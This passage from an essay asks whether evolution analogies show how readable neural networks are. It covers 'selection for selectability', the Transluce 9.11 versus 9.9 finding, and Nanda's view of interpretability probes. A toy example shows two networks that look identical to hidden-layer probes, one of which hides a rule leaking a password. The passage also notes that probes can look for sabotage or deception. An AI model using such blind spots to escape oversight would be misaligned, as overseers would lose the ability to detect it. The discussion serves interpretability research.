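Pope goes further and says that once people understand why something happened in evolution, and see that the cause is absent from AI development, they have no reason to cite evolution. Zvi Mowshowitz objects, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, that the same standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. Evolution is a guide to the readability of AI systems only where the relevant cause is present in both. Natural selection and gradient descent both reward behaviour regardless of internal order. Gradient descent has no genome or cycle of birth and death, so any order or disorder that comes from those will not carry over.

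### Searches that shape their own variation

A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong accepts the comparison with evolution but suggests a more optimistic conclusion. It argues that, besides acting on an organism's present traits, selection over long periods favours genomes whose common mutations produce useful kinds of change. The essay calls this "selection for selectability".

In the essay's toy example, the environment keeps switching between favouring tall, happy animals and short, sad ones. A lineage that can flip both traits with one common mutation adapts sooner after each switch than one that needs several rare mutations. If the slower lineage takes τ generations longer to adapt in each period of T generations, and has a fitness disadvantage s during that delay, the faster one has an average fitness advantage of sτ/T per generation. With s = 2%, τ = 50 and T = 1,000, the advantage is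 only 0.1%, but over 10,000 generations it multiplies the faster lineage's numbers relative to the slower one's by about 22,000.

The essay then sets two equations side by side. In quantitative genetics, the average change in a population's traits is

Δz = Gβ

where β is the pressure of selection on each trait and G describes how heritable traits vary together. If height and happiness each have variance 1 and covariance 0.8, selection for height alone, β = (1, 0), changes the traits by (1, 0.8), so happiness rises too. For a small gradient step in a neural network, the change in its outputs is

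Δf = −ηK∇L

where η is the learning rate, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to the outputs, and K describes how a weight change that alters one output alters the others. The two-weight network shows K at work. The gradient step that raised its output for the input 2 from 1 to 1.54 also raised its output for the input 1 from 0.5 to 0.77, although that input was not in the training data.

K can stay almost fixed during training, or it can change so that the network's easiest directions of change match the patterns in the data, which researchers call feature learning. The essay compares feature learning to a genome coming to match its environment. It notes that G often has only a few large directions of variation, and that fine-tuning a language model also needs only a few. From such parallels, it suggests that some kind of sparse or interpretable structure may arise in the solutions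 of any large optimisation process. It adds that anything evolution and SGD both produce cannot show what is peculiar to SGD, which would limit this whole comparison.

One commenter on the essay doubted that selection for selectability is a major force in most of biology, because mutations usually spread for their direct benefit, not because they make later mutations more useful. The author largely agreed that evolution rarely sacrifices present fitness for future adaptability, and proposed that nearly harmless variation accumulates and later proves useful. Another commenter pointed out that biologists know very little about how G changes over time, since the measurements are laborious and mostly old. A third objected that evolution strategies and genetic algorithms behave completely differently.

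The experimental evidence is also divided. Kashtan and Alon's circuits became modular when the goal alternated, as this account predicts, but later simulations of gene networks found no such effect. A network can also change mainly along a few directions and still be unreadable, because each direction may involve millions of weights.

### What researchers can read so far

Opening a trained network is more informative than any of these analogies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that conventional wisdom had for decades treated such models as inscrutable black boxes, and that this had changed. The change is only partial. Yudkowsky and Soares recount that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US and UK governments that recent advances had resolved the black-box problem. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded that almost any machine-learning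 researcher should have known this was false.

Their favourite success, as of December 2024, came from the research lab Transluce. Language models of the time often ranked 9.11 above 9.9. The Transluce team collected the texts that most strongly activated each unit in a small version of Llama 3.1, and had another AI summarise them in English. When the model compared the two numbers, some of the most active units were linked to the September 11 attacks, or to dates and Bible verses, in which 9.11 comes after 9.9. Suppressing the date and Bible units made the model answer correctly.

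Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but noted that fixing the same mistake in a five-line program would have been trivial. He and Soares compare it with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's engineers could say exactly what every number in the program meant. Yudkowsky and Soares say interpretability researchers mostly study activations, which show what an AI is thinking, and less often study the weights, which would show why it thinks that.

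Two networks can have the same readable features and behave differently. Suppose each has a hidden unit A that is 1 when someone asks for a password and a hidden unit B that is 1 when that person is an administrator. The first network gives out the password when A + B is above 1.5, so only administrators can get it. The second gives it out when A − B is above 0.5, so everyone except administrators can get it. Any probe of the hidden layers gives identical results for both. The difference is easy to see in the output weights of a network this small, but in a large model the corresponding rule may run through many layers and thousands of units.

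Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely but now has a more modest aim. In an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded in July 2025, he suggested that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful alongside other safety methods. Probes can check with little compute whether a model represents something like sabotage or deception, but he said that finding such a representation does not by itself show that the model is misaligned. Researchers still have to find out what role the representation plays.
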